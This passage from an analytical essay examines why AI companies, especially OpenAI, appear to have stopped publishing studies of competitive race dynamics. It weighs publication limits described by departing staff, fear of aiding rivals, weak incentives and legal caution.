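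There is better evidence that companies withhold research for fear of helping rivals. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may keep safety research private because it could help competitors or foreign governments, or simply because writing papers takes work. Strauss and colleagues found that publication fell at several institutions between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. They cite a suggestion that Google DeepMind is deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons, though they think its change from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini probably contributed too.

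Rivals who read a company's analysis of how they would respond to a launch in March or September would learn that it was considering both months. That is a good reason to keep the analysis secret until the launch, and perhaps for a year afterwards. But a rival could probably learn little today from OpenAI's forecasts about GPT-4. OpenAI has also revealed more sensitive information when it saw a reason to, as when Pachocki published its loss figures despite expecting them to help competitors judge OpenAI's position.

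### What people said when they left

The remaining explanation is that managers decide what staff may publish. Departing employees are the best witnesses to this, because they know the rules and no longer have to follow all of them. But they may be disappointed with their former employer or have new organisations to promote.

Miles Brundage co-wrote the 2019 paper on competition with Askell and later led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams. By his account, his teams drove the company's first several system cards. He left in October 2024 after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gives several reasons, including a wish to be less biased and a lack of time for research he considered important. He also writes that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that it was hard for him to publish on all the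 topics he cared about.

Brundage thinks it is reasonable for a company to limit what its researchers publish, and he helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but for him "the constraints have become too much." He doesn't list the topics he had trouble publishing on, but in the same post he describes companies cutting corners because they assume others will and can't check whether they do. This is close to what he and Askell wrote about in 2019. He wanted to pursue such questions from outside the industry. OpenAI then split up his AGI readiness team, moving its economists under a new chief economist and most of the remaining members to other teams.

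Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, whom OpenAI had credited for forecasting work on GPT-4, complained more bluntly to Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

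A similar dispute arose over economic research at OpenAI. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had studied how people use ChatGPT, left the company in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relies on WIRED's reporting, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of the team left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that OpenAI had reportedly become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace.

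Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the company in an internal message after Cunningham left. OpenAI could fairly argue that any employer checks research before publishing it under its name, especially when journalists will treat a tentative estimate of job losses as the company's official forecast. Cunningham now works at METR, where his work includes modelling recursive self-improvement.

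Brundage and Kokotajlo had worked on OpenAI's most important publications about race dynamics, and both later complained about limits on publishing. The timing fits their complaints, since OpenAI published on the subject in 2019 and March 2023, then apparently stopped. Later in 2023, Altman reprimanded Toner for a paper that criticised ChatGPT's effect on competitors. But these accounts don't prove that OpenAI suppressed a study of its effect on rivals. Neither Brundage, Kokotajlo nor Cunningham appears to have said that it did, and Cunningham's complaint is known only through leaked messages.

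There is less sign of such control at Anthropic. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and sound more frightened in private, but Hubinger and Marks answered him publicly within days and agreed with much of what he said. Anthropic also let METR criticise its risk report and publish conclusions that Anthropic didn't control. Anthropic does redact information about its own research, but the reason it gives is that the information could help other labs.

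### A subject with no deadline

David Robinson's resignation in October 2026 suggests a more mundane reason. Robinson had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework. He was therefore probably as well placed as anyone to bring back the section on acceleration from the GPT-4 system card.

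News reports on Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic* describe a complaint about haste and don't mention any trouble publishing. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and called for layers of safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power. He praised his former colleagues as smart, hard-working and trying to make good choices. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his view that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

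Twelve launches in three and a half years is an average of one every three and a half months. A team on that schedule has to finish the tests that the safety framework requires, but it can easily drop a section that nobody requires. If this is what happened, competition helped to prevent OpenAI from studying race dynamics, and no manager had to forbid the work.

Delaney and colleagues expect companies to do more safety research when it improves their reputation, helps them comply with regulations or makes their models more useful. Research on human feedback, which makes chatbots more helpful, was by far the largest category in their survey. A study of competitive acceleration wouldn't improve any product, regulators don't appear to require one, and it could help or hurt a company's reputation.

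Of the six explanations, control by managers has the best direct evidence at OpenAI, because several people who worked there described it. Fear of helping rivals is better documented at Anthropic, and it may also matter at Google DeepMind, where there is little first-hand testimony. But neither would suppress much research unless somebody wanted to do it. The lack of any incentive to do this research is probably the more basic problem, and it also explains the neglect of topics unrelated to rivals, such as chatbot addiction.

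### What companies may know privately

Companies may have studied their effect on the race without publishing anything, and some relevant unpublished work almost certainly exists. Brundage writes that he had already told OpenAI's executives and board a fair amount about the gaps he saw in the company's readiness for AGI, and most of that advice remains unpublished. Anthropic's private risk report gave a central estimate of the company's research speed-up, which the public version left out.

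Any company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing power also has commercial reasons to predict what its rivals will do. Before choosing a launch date, its strategists presumably ask whether Google will respond with a new model or a lower price. OpenAI asked its forecasters nearly the same question in 2023. The strategists would be trying to win customers rather than avoid a race, but their forecasts could serve either purpose.

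The subscribers' suit might reveal some of this material. If it reaches discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other, the plaintiffs could ask for any analysis of how one company's pace affects another's. The companies' lawyers know this and may advise against writing such an analysis down. A company that followed their advice would know little more about its effect on rivals than outsiders do.
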